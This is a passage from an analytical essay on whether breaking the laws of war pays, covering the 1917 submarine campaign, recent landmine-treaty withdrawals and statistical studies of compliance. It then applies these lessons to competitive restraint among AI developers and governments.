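Germany had tried attacking ships without warning in 1915. In May of that year a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. After further incidents and an American threat to break off relations, Germany promised in May 1916 that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning or without saving lives. By the end of that year, the submarines were still sinking over 300,000 tons of shipping a month, mostly within those limits.

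But Germany was running short of food because of the British blockade, and its army had suffered heavy losses at Verdun and on the Somme. On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the naval staff, argued in a memorandum to the army's leaders that unrestricted submarine warfare would make Britain ask for peace within five months.

His calculation was simple. About 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, of which roughly 3 million belonged to neutral countries. Submarines freed from the rules would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. Fear would drive away another two fifths of the neutral ships, about 1.2 million tons. Britain would therefore lose

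(5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3) / 10.75 = 4.2 / 10.75 ≈ 39%

of its supply shipping. Holtzendorff thought it couldn't survive such a loss, especially after a poor harvest in North America had forced it to fetch grain from further away. He wanted to start by 1 February so that Britain would give in before its own next harvest, by about 1 August.

He accepted that the United States might enter the war, but expected Britain to collapse before American troops could make a difference. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan because he feared it would bring the United States into the war. At a meeting on 9 January 1917, he found the leaders of the navy and army united against him and gave way. The Kaiser approved the campaign.

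The navy's forecast of how much shipping it would sink was good. Submarines sank about 650,000 tons a month on average between February and June, and about 860,000 in April alone. But Britain did not ask for peace. It cut less important imports, grew more food at home and pressed neutral shipowners to keep sailing.

Britain also began to organise convoys, in which warships escort merchant ships in groups. The naval staff had resisted this, partly because published figures suggested that about 2,500 ships arrived in British ports each week, too many to escort. Most were small coastal vessels, and only about 140 were ocean-going ships. A convoy is only slightly easier to find than a single ship, so grouping ships left most of the sea empty, and a submarine that found a convoy had to attack near its escorts. The first trial convoy left Gibraltar in May 1917. By the end of the year, monthly shipping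 losses had fallen to around 400,000 tons.

The United States broke off relations with Germany on 3 February and declared war on 6 April. Germany's secret offer of an alliance to Mexico had added to American anger, but Pape (1996) writes in *Bombing to Win* that the submarine campaign led directly to the American decision. Britain, which had been running out of ways to pay for American supplies, could now borrow from the American government. About two million American soldiers had reached France by the time Germany asked for an armistice.

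Both explanations fit this case. Blockade and stalemate made German leaders willing to gamble. The navy had been pressing for unrestricted attacks for two years, and it supplied the plan and an estimate of what the plan would achieve. The estimate was far more accurate about how much shipping submarines could sink than about how Britain and the United States would respond.

### Mines and cluster munitions near Russia

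States have recently withdrawn from the Ottawa treaty on anti-personnel landmines while at peace. Russia never joined the treaty and has used these mines extensively in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and their forces needed to be free to use any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern flank. Finland, which has a land border of over 1,300 kilometres with Russia, announced similar plans two weeks later.

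The three Baltic states' withdrawals from the treaty took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five countries were then free to make and store the mines again. They had all said they would continue to follow the other laws of war, including those that protect civilians.

Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, making it the first country to leave the treaty. The government said that Russia was using these weapons and that Lithuania could not risk giving up anything that would help its defence. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined.

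Ukraine is in a different legal position because it is at war. It belongs to the Ottawa treaty, but in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply it with anti-personnel mines. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to leave in June 2025, and the following month Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a withdrawal by a country at war can't take effect until the war ends. Other members have objected and consider Ukraine still bound. The rule on wartime withdrawal is meant to stop members from dropping the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave before it starts.

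Supporters of the withdrawals say mines let a small army slow a larger one and force it onto routes that defenders can cover with artillery. They point to the summer of 2023, when dense Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive.

Critics doubt that the banned mines add much. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study for the ICRC, examined 26 conflicts and found few in which these mines had an important effect on the outcome. Minefields need soldiers to watch and maintain them, and they can obstruct the army that laid them. The treaty also permits charges that a soldier sets off by remote control and anti-vehicle mines, which did much of the damage to Ukrainian armour in 2023. The best reply is that anti-personnel mines make it dangerous to clear anti-vehicle mines by hand, though this makes them a useful addition to a defence rather than its basis.

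The threat from Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, arguing that withdrawals weaken the stigma against mines. Finland had joined only in 2012, after years of resistance from people who thought its army needed mines, so its government was returning to an old military preference when it left.

### Signs that a limit was about to fail

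In the submarine and bombing cases, governments were often already preparing to drop the limits before the event they later used as justification. In July 1940, Churchill discussed bombing Berlin with the head of Bomber Command and asked for the option to be ready by 1 September. German bombers happened to hit London a week before that deadline.

Officials also made exceptions before they gave up a rule openly. On 22 September 1939 a German naval staff paper suggested "silent approval" for sinking darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, provided that captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order. But the captain of U-30, who returned from patrol at the end of that month, gave much the same excuse for sinking the *Athenia*.

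Leaders often got their estimates of what an action would achieve from the service that wanted to take it. In 1940 RAF intelligence reported, with little objective evidence, that its early raids were having large effects on German morale. Holtzendorff's figures also came from the navy that would carry out the campaign.

Another sign was that governments stopped fearing the outsiders who had held them back. American protests restrained German submarines in 1916, but by January 1917 German leaders had convinced themselves that American entry would come too late to matter.

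Anyone who studies only failed limits will easily find such signs, so we should also look for them where a limit held. The limit on gas held, though some of the signs were present. By the summer of 1944 the RAF had a list of German cities to attack with gas, and Churchill wanted to know whether using it would be worthwhile. But the RAF preferred explosives and incendiaries, and did not want to give up bomber space to a weapon it trusted less.

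## Do belligerents that break the rules win more often?

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz thought that if one side in a war holds back and the other doesn't, the ruthless side "will gain the upper hand". Germany gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 and lost the war, but it might have lost anyway, and a single war can't show whether breaking the rules usually helps a belligerent win. To find out, researchers need many wars and a fair way to compare the belligerents in them.

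### Why a simple count misleads

Comparing how often violators and other belligerents won cannot alone show whether breaking the rules helps, because a belligerent's military position affects both its conduct and its chances of winning. Downes found that states are more likely to target civilians in long, costly wars. *Targeting Civilians in War* says that in some wars, such as the Gulf War of 1991, democracies beat weak opponents so quickly that they could win without targeting civilians. Both patterns would make violators appear less successful, whatever their violations achieved. But a strong state may break the rules because nobody can punish it, which would make violators appear more successful.

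Some invented numbers show how large these distortions can be. Suppose 100 strong belligerents and 100 weak ones go to war. A strong belligerent that keeps the rules wins 80% of the time, and a weak one 20%. Breaking the rules raises any belligerent's chance of winning by 10 percentage points in the first case below and lowers it by 10 points in the second.

| | Kept the rules | Broke the rules |
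|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: violations help, and the weak commit most of them** | | |
| Strong belligerents | 72 of 90 won (80%) | 9 of 10 won (90%) |
| Weak belligerents | 2 of 10 won (20%) | 27 of 90 won (30%) |
| All | 74 of 100 won | 36 of 100 won |
| **Case 2: violations hurt, and the strong commit most of them** | | |
| Strong belligerents | 8 of 10 won (80%) | 63 of 90 won (70%) |
| Weak belligerents | 18 of 90 won (20%) | 1 of 10 won (10%) |
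| All | 26 of 100 won | 64 of 100 won |

In case 1, violators won half as often as belligerents that followed the rules, although breaking the rules improved their chances. In case 2, violators won more than twice as often, although breaking the rules reduced their chances.

Some belligerents break the rules under great pressure, as Germany did in early 1917, while others break them when they are in no danger, as many of the colonial powers in MacDonald's study did. Researchers therefore try to compare belligerents in similar positions. They have to judge those positions from measures such as population, military spending and number of allies, but the governments involved knew much more about how their wars were going.

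### The record of wars between states

States that targeted civilians tended to win their wars, according to Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran's *Targeting Civilians to Win?* (2010), but Downes and Cochran seldom credit the targeting with the victory.

Belanger (2014), in *Fear, Hope, and War*, used Morrow and Jo's scores for belligerents' conduct across the whole range of rules to examine whether better conduct went with better results. His data cover 48 wars from 1899 to 1991 and 111 pairs of enemies, with each side counted separately. For each rule, he multiplied the two four-point scores, for seriousness and frequency, and squared the result, so occasional minor violations score 16 and massive ones 256. He then compared each side's total with its enemy's, adjusting for 14 other factors, including military spending, allies and who attacked first.

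The side that complied more with the rules tended to do better. In an average case, a side's chance of winning or drawing was between 60% and 74%, depending on the model. Moving from low to high compliance on one of the nine rules raised that chance by 12 to 18 points in Belanger's main model. The lower figures are for the final political outcome and the highest is for the immediate military one. These outcomes can differ, as they did for France, which lost to Germany in 1940 but was among the victors in 1945.

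Belanger also tested each rule separately in 12 ways, using his own model and three that other researchers had published:

| Rule | Better conduct went with better results | No clear effect | Better conduct went with worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Civilians | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Cultural property | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Declaring war before attacking | 7 | 5 | 0 |
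| The wounded | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Bombing | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Conduct at sea | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Ceasefires | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Ceasefires are the clear exception. The side that was more faithful to its truces did worse in every test, though Belanger has only 71 cases here, and none in which a side ignored its truces completely. He suggests that a side can keep a truce for long enough to set up a betrayal. That makes sense, because an enemy that trusts a ceasefire will be less prepared for an attack, and the side that breaks it can strike before the enemy is ready.

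If states break rules because they are losing, most violations should come after a war has turned against them. Belanger checked this by finding the date after which one side won every remaining battle. About 77% of first violations came before that date, typically a year and a half before. This is evidence against the idea that states break rules mainly because they are losing, but it doesn't rule that out, because leaders can despair of winning long before the last run of lost battles, as Germany's did in the winter of 1916–17.

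The findings depend heavily on the two world wars, which supply 41% of Belanger's cases and two thirds of the worst scores. Only three belligerents got the worst possible score on four rules: Germany against France in the First World War, and Germany against the Soviet Union and Japan against the United States in the Second. All three ended up on the losing side. When Belanger left out both world wars, a side's own conduct no longer had a statistically significant effect on its chances of winning, although good conduct by its enemy still reduced them.

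Other checks gave mixed results. Because one side's victory is always the other's defeat, Belanger tried keeping only one side of each pair, but the results changed arbitrarily with the side he chose. In Downes's published model of victory, compliance made little difference until Belanger changed the type of regression and added two more factors. The records may also be biased, because victors open the archives of defeated states and put those states' leaders on trial.

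The data give little support to the claim that violators generally win. But they are weaker evidence that good conduct causes victory, because a government that treats prisoners well may also have better generals or more sensible war aims.

*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter, 2001) examines 53 attempts between 1917 and 1999 to force a government to give way by bombing it. Bombing was more likely to succeed when it exposed the enemy's armed forces to defeat, while making civilians more vulnerable had no clear effect. This counts against Trenchard's belief that the effect on morale mattered most, and it suggests that bombers often gave up little by concentrating on military targets, which the law allowed them to attack.

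### Harder resistance and fewer surrenders

Violations can provoke an enemy to fight harder. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor without declaring war and damaged much of the American battleship fleet. But Japan's leaders hoped for a short war followed by a negotiated peace, and the attack made Americans too angry to negotiate one.

Soldiers also have less reason to surrender if they expect their captors to kill or torture them. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Reiter and Allan Stam suggested that enemy soldiers surrender sooner to democracies because they expect decent treatment, and that this helps democracies win. Belanger points out that Reiter and Stam did not test this. His own results on prisoners are consistent with it but don't show how many enemy soldiers surrendered, or why.

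The German army learned in Russia that killing prisoners can make the enemy fight longer. In June 1941 it ordered its troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers, known as commissars. Front-line commanders soon complained that the commissars, who expected to be shot if captured, were making their units hold out. Hitler suspended the order in May 1942, hoping that surrounded Soviet troops would surrender more readily. In the last weeks of the war, many German soldiers fled west to surrender to the Americans or the British because they expected worse treatment from the Soviet army.

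How soldiers expect to be treated as prisoners is only one influence on surrender. Ryan Grauer's *Why Do Soldiers Give Up on the Battlefield?* (2012) explains surrender through soldiers' instinct for self-preservation, so the dangers of fighting on matter as well as the dangers of captivity. In *Until the Bitter End?* (2017), Lehmann and Zhukov argue that fighting on makes sense for a soldier only if his comrades will fight too, and that he judges this by what troops in a similar position did before. Surrender can then spread from one battle to the next, even if the enemy's treatment of prisoners never changes.

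The military historian John Lynn argues that most soldiers become prisoners because their commanders decide to surrender, rather than by their own choice. At Singapore in February 1942, about 80,000 British, Indian and Australian troops became prisoners because their general surrendered. Only a day or so earlier, Japanese soldiers had killed patients and staff at one of the city's military hospitals. Fear of Japanese captivity did not stop him from surrendering, because his water supply was failing and he had a million civilians to consider.

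Researchers still know little about how large the effect is. Lehmann and Zhukov note that political scientists have mostly studied whole wars instead of the individual battles in which soldiers surrender. A 1997 article by Reiter and Stam is one of the few exceptions.

### Outsiders who punish violators

Third parties can enforce the rules by entering the war, as the United States did in the First World War. More often they withhold loans, weapons or trade, and a belligerent that expects this may show restraint to avoid it.

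In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2014), Alyssa Prorok and Benjamin Appel argue that an outsider needs both a motive and a means to punish violations. Democracies that value human rights and the rule of law have the motive. Allies, trading partners and fellow members of international organizations have the means, because they can withdraw benefits they already give the belligerent. Prorok and Appel therefore expected the treaties protecting civilians to work best for states that had ratified them and had strong democratic partners. They found strong support for this in data on all wars between states from 1900 to 2003.

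This can be true even though Valentino and colleagues, who studied wars from the same years, found that states bound by the treaties killed no fewer civilians. Ratification may do nothing on average because many of the states that ratify have no partner that will hold them to the treaties. A less encouraging explanation is that states with close democratic partners may differ from others in ways that would have led them to spare civilians anyway.

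An outside power is unlikely to punish a belligerent for breaking the rules if it needs that belligerent to win, even if the outside power is a democracy. The United States kept helping Iraq against Iran in the 1980s while Iraq was using poison gas, because it did not want Iran to win.

Rebels can benefit from outside pressure too. When they spare civilians and the government commits atrocities, Western governments and international organizations become more likely to act against the government.

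### Losing control of one's own troops

Armies need soldiers who will kill and stop killing on command, and officers have long worried that men allowed to murder or loot freely will stop obeying other orders. In May 1941, a German decree released military courts from the duty to prosecute soldiers for crimes against Soviet civilians. Eleven days later, the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, ordered officers to prevent arbitrary excesses and keep their men under control, because he wanted soldiers to be brutal only when their commanders chose.

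Belanger asked whether violators did badly because they were undisciplined, and found that the worst violations were usually official policy. The most extreme cases averaged 4.7 on Morrow and Jo's scale of central control, which runs from 1 for no violations to 5 for clear evidence that the state intended them. In Somalia's war against Ethiopia, for example, the defence ministry reportedly ordered troops in October 1977 to take no prisoners, and they shot thousands. Poor discipline is therefore unlikely to explain why the worst violators tended to lose. These data don't show whether ordered atrocities damage discipline later.

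### Where ruthless methods worked

Most of the evidence that brutality works comes from wars against insurgents. Yet according to Siroky and Dzutsati, scholars and strategists generally consider selective violence, which is aimed at particular people, more effective than indiscriminate violence. A 2006 review cited at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which collective violence against civilians had provoked more rebellion.

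Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, gives reasons to distrust much of that evidence. Researchers often rely on the stories of people who joined the rebels after an attack, and so miss those who considered joining but stayed at home. A rise in the number of rebel groups can also be mistaken for a sign that a reprisal backfired. In 1941, after partisans destroyed a German convoy, German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo. The number of partisan bands in the region later rose from 39 to 74 because existing bands split up, as German violence had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups. Repression kept attacks down in that region until autumn 1943, when people could see that Germany was losing the war.

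Lyall's own evidence comes from Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, when Russian artillery at two bases fired on villages. The 159 strikes he recorded killed at least 265 people. Seventy-one per cent of the shelling came from a base at Shali, whose gunners followed a doctrine of firing at random times, without any sign of enemy movement. The rest came from the main Russian base at Khankala, where accidents and drunken soldiers were the usual causes.

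This gave Lyall something close to an experiment. If the gunners had picked the most rebellious villages, he could not have separated the effects of shelling from the reasons for it. But the villages they hit were much like the ones they missed. To be safer still, he matched each shelled village with a similar one that the guns had spared, taking into account such things as population, poverty, altitude and recent rebel attacks. He then counted the average number of rebel attacks in each group of villages over 90 days:

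| | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar villages, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages, a reduction of 24%. Lyall estimates that this meant about 80 fewer attacks in total and saved about 71 Russian soldiers and their Chechen allies, although the number saved could be anywhere from 25 to 120. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, so the rebels had not simply moved there. The result also held for each base separately, so even the mostly accidental and drunken shelling reduced attacks.

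The result is striking because shelling seemed likely to backfire in Chechnya, where custom puts pressure on people to avenge their relatives. Lyall suggests that villagers may have blamed the rebels for drawing the shelling, or concluded that the rebels could not protect them. Rebels who depend on villagers for food and shelter can't easily ignore such complaints.

He notes that the finding covers only the 90 days after each strike, not the outcome of the war, and doesn't show whether Russia would have done better by trying to win people over. He also couldn't track individuals, so his figures would miss a man who left a shelled village and joined fighters in a distant district a year later. The shelling didn't end the war quickly. It was still going on in 2006, and it damaged or destroyed 78 houses in the village of Serzhen-Yurt that year alone, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Pacifying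 Chechnya with Artillery*.

Russia also had unusual advantages. It had almost 80,000 soldiers in a territory the size of New Jersey. The rebels operated mostly near their own villages, and by 2005 only 500 to 750 were still active. Russian public opposition to the abuses was weak. An army with fewer troops, or one whose government depended on foreign goodwill, could not count on the same results.

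Some armies have gone further and removed the population. During the South African War of 1899–1902, British forces burned Boer farms and moved civilians into camps, where tens of thousands died. This deprived the Boer guerrillas of food and shelter, and they accepted British rule in May 1902. In the Vietnamese province of Dinh Tuong, heavy American shelling drove villagers into government-run camps and broke up the networks that had supported the Viet Cong. The method worked against local guerrillas in both wars, but the United States still lost in Vietnam. The enemy there also had a regular army and a secure base in the north, and American voters could end their country's part in the fighting.

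*How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), by Ivan Arreguín-Toft, concludes that barbarism, which he defines as deliberate or systematic harm to non-combatants, had become a poor strategy for powerful states by the second half of the twentieth century. He argues that it could defeat guerrillas but made a lasting peace harder to achieve. In the wars he studied, fought between very unequal opponents since 1800, the stronger side won about 88% in the first half of the nineteenth century, but slightly under half between 1950 and 1998.

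Restraint may have contributed to the strong side's decline. Irajpanah (2025), in *The Balance of Restraint*, found that wars between unequal opponents became much longer after 1918, while wars between equals did not. She argues that nineteenth-century norms against guerrilla warfare had favoured strong armies, because weaker opponents who fought in the open usually lost. As those norms faded, weak belligerents could hide, avoid battle and survive. Meanwhile, a norm against brutality made it less acceptable for armies to respond to guerrillas with the brutal methods they had traditionally used.

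This is some of the best evidence that limits can hurt powerful states. But the harm Irajpanah measures is longer wars, which those states don't necessarily lose. She also found that wars were shorter when both sides showed restraint and longer when neither did, so limits are mainly a problem for a strong power when they are unequal. It is also unclear how much strong powers held back, because she found that many of them, especially liberal states, responded to the norm by turning to other forms of indiscriminate violence.

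Rebels who attack civilians usually lack the advantages that Russia had in Chechnya. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), Page Fortna compared rebel groups that used terrorism in civil wars between 1989 and 2004 with groups that did not. Nearly all rebel groups harm some civilians, so she counted a group as terrorist only if it ran a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against them. The groups that used terrorism were less likely to achieve their political aims, but their wars lasted longer. The bias in case 1 of the table may explain part of this, because weak groups may turn to terrorism when they have few other options. Fortna tried to adjust for each group's strength and still found that terrorism did more harm than good to the rebels' cause. But terrorism may help them avoid destruction. If so, competition could leave more such groups fighting even though few achieve their aims.

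## How far the comparison with war fits AI

Breaking the rules helped some belligerents and hurt others, so AI developers can't tell from the history of war whether restraint would benefit them. That history does suggest six conditions that help a limit last, though few wartime limits met all of them. For instance, nobody inspected gas depots during the Second World War, yet the limit on gas in Europe survived, probably in part because gas had so little military value.

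| Condition | Example from war | AI companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit costs little | Gas added little to what strong armies could already do | Varies from limit to limit | Mostly unknown, because military uses of AI are new |
| Violations are visible | Swiss and Red Cross delegates visited prison camps | Outsiders see released products but not training | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
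| Each side can answer in kind | Britain and Germany held each other's soldiers | Weakly: copying a violation does the violator little harm | Weakly for safety rules, better for weapons |
| Both sides expect a long contest | Britain and Germany for most of the Second World War | Only if nobody expects a decisive lead soon | Same |
| Leaders control their own agents | Ukrainian abuse of prisoners mostly stopped at official camps | Good control of staff, imperfect control of models | Weaker as armies hand more decisions to software |
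| Outsiders penalize violators | American threats restrained German submarines in 1916 | Yes, where regulators, courts or customers act | Rarely, if the violator is a great power |

How burdensome a limit seems depends partly on who is judging it. A company loses few customers by refusing to explain how to make sarin, but it could lose many by delaying a new model for a month. Legro's work on the Second World War suggests that habits matter too. A company that has always competed by releasing models quickly will probably resist a limit on releases, much as the RAF resisted limits on bombing.

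Control is a bigger problem for AI developers than for most armies, because a developer can't simply order a model to obey. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that military AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", the kind that complex systems produce even when people follow the rules. Reliable obedience is also risky, because an enemy gains more by faking protected status when an army's machines respect it faithfully. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a hypothetical targeting system that holds its fire because a convoy is sending medical signals, after which the convoy launches armed drones.

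### What arms control needs

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to limit weapons, from antiquity to recent limits on cluster munitions. It concludes that a limit's success depends on whether it is desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value relative to its perceived horribleness, which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply with it in practice, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them have to agree.

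Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important part of desirability, but not the only part. If it were, they argue, far more states would use gas, since the threat alone forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks. Unlike Legro, they think the limits on submarines and bombing failed because they allowed a weapon against some targets but not others. Such rules proved harder to sustain in war than complete bans.

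A complete ban on military AI would be too vague to work. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They think states could still limit particular uses of AI, as they limited particular products of industry. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would be clear. But models would keep improving under a cap as developers found better algorithms and data (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), so the cap would no longer mark where the danger begins.

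*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives a similar list but adds enforceability. Scharre and Lamberth think that during war, fear of the enemy's response is what enforces a limit.

### Retaliation that hardly hurts

Fear of retaliation is weaker in AI development than in war. An army that answers gas with gas injures the enemy. If one company halves its safety testing and a rival does the same, the rival only takes away the first company's advantage, and the public now faces two careless companies. The prospect of being matched may still deter a company that wants to protect its lead, but it won't deter one that expects its rivals to reduce testing anyway.

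Governments have other ways to punish each other. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade if China won't agree to pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. It also argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a more aggressive proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to attack critical AI infrastructure. Carrying out either threat would hurt a rival more than careless testing would. But Morrow found little evidence that warring states punish a violation of one rule by breaking another, and an attack on a data centre could itself start a war.

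A leading AI developer that slows down may also slow its followers, whereas an army that gives up gas doesn't reduce the enemy's supply. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American restraint would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil (train their own models on) and less to steal. This helps only while the followers depend on the leader.

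### Accidents that hurt the careless

A developer has a selfish reason for restraint if its own shortcuts could harm it. Suppose a shortcut brings a gain G and a probability p of an accident that would cost the developer L and everyone else M. A selfish developer takes the shortcut if

G > pL

although the expected harm to everyone is p(L + M). If G is 10, p is 5%, L is 100 and M is 900, the developer expects to lose 5 and gain 10, so it goes ahead. The total expected harm is 50. Self-interest therefore prevents some shortcuts, but not those where other people would bear most of the damage.

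Competitors may not show restraint even when they face a large risk themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players who won or tied risked a setback, and the risk was greater the more often they had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

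Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Their opponent's previous choice was a better predictor, with players more likely to choose Unsafe after the opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these last two patterns in exploratory analyses after their main hypotheses had failed, so both need another test. Volunteers playing for small sums may also be more reckless than a company with a board and lawyers.

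The researchers then built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. With strong selection, always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent's last move, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then do the same. So accident risk can favour restraint if it is high enough and players learn from results, but developers may get few chances to learn from a disaster.

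### Fast replacement and decisive leads

States usually survive defeat. Germany lost both world wars and is still a state. Developers, by contrast, often replace an AI model within months, so selection can act much faster on models than on states, and researchers can watch it happen. A constraint can outlast the model, because the developer can train the next one in the same way.

Short product cycles might help reciprocity, since a company that cheats may face a response within weeks. But reciprocity also depends on both sides expecting their later choices to matter. In the earlier prisoner game, restraint could last if the weight on the next month, δ, was at least 0.5. If there is a chance h each month that one side gains a lead so large that nothing either side does afterwards matters, that weight falls to δ(1 − h).

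If δ is 0.8, restraint can survive a monthly chance of up to 37.5% that one side wins a decisive lead. If the payoff from a violation is 9 instead of 5, restraint fails once that chance exceeds about 6%. The temptation to cheat is greater if cheating also makes a side more likely to win the lead. Believing that a decisive lead is likely enough can make restraint fail, even if the belief is as mistaken as Germany's hope of a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941.

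Fast development also makes it risky to stay bound by a treaty. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months. He therefore recommends letting a state leave an agreement on four months' notice, so it could respond if an outsider started to catch up. In a study of 86 international agreements, nearly three quarters had longer notice periods.

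### Software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can count missiles, but a guided bomb with forbidden software may look just like one without it. Scharre and Lamberth add that a state could install the forbidden software after the inspectors leave. Even for physical weapons, inspection has been unusual. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones for other arms, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

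A limit can fail if violations take too long to detect. In the original prisoner game at δ = 0.8, steady restraint is worth 15. A violation is worth slightly less, about 14.8, if the other side discovers it after three months, but about 16.8 if discovery takes four months.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

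Hardware is the easiest part of AI to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit them now, but visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

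Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. The three technical methods are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. The human methods are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

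Pacing poses a further problem because the same chips can serve customers, test safety or build a stronger model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and let an outside auditor check what share goes to improving capabilities. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic method would fail under strong pressure to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, which would be accurate enough to detect a cut of this size. The weak point is that, as they admit, it is hard to say exactly which research counts as improving capabilities.

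### Industrial safety as a better comparison

War may be the wrong model for AI. The EU's AI Act borrows from product-safety law instead. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of that approach object that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy might not work for AI.

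Aviation is an attractive alternative comparison because aircraft makers compete fiercely under strict limits. They can't sell an airliner for passenger service until a regulator has certified it, and regulators can ground it later. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the plane in March 2019. In nuclear power, rivals came to police each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up a joint institute to inspect their plants, because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

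These industries answer to an outside authority that can force them to comply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that arms control has no such authority. Aviation also became safe by learning from many crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. And a regulator doesn't remove competitive pressure. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to match a new Airbus, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing.

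A case from Scharre and Lamberth shows that a limit on weapons depends heavily on how far the authority enforcing it reaches. After Japan's civil wars ended in 1603, the new government moved the country's gunsmiths to one city, paid them salaries and ordered very few guns. Firearms almost disappeared from Japanese warfare for 250 years. In 1853 an American squadron arrived with far heavier guns than the two-century-old cannon on the coast, and Japan soon began to rearm.

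Industrial safety is therefore the better comparison for companies under a government willing to enforce its rules. War is a better guide to relations between governments, and to companies whose own government cannot enforce its rules on their main rivals.

### What to expect if the comparison holds

The history and the differences lead to four predictions about AI:

1. **Cheap limits will outlast expensive ones.** Companies will keep refusing requests that few customers make, but weaken promises that delay their products. A company that kept a costly limit for years while a close rival ignored it would be evidence against this.
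2. **Developers that are behind will loosen their limits first**, often soon after a rival has done so. The prediction fails if leaders loosen theirs just as often, or if the timing has nothing to do with rivals.
3. **Limits that outsiders can check and penalize will last longer** than limits on training or internal use that only the developer can observe. If private promises prove equally durable, enforcement matters less than the wartime record suggests.
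4. **Companies will abandon limits more often than they will fail because of them**, even though their models come and go quickly. Cautious companies that kept their promises and steadily lost ground to similar but less cautious ones would support the selection argument instead.

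## Constrained AI systems against less constrained ones

AI researchers can measure how much a safeguard reduces a model's performance by running the same model with and without it. They can also have models compete against each other many times, and change the rules to see whether a different model wins.

### What a safety filter costs

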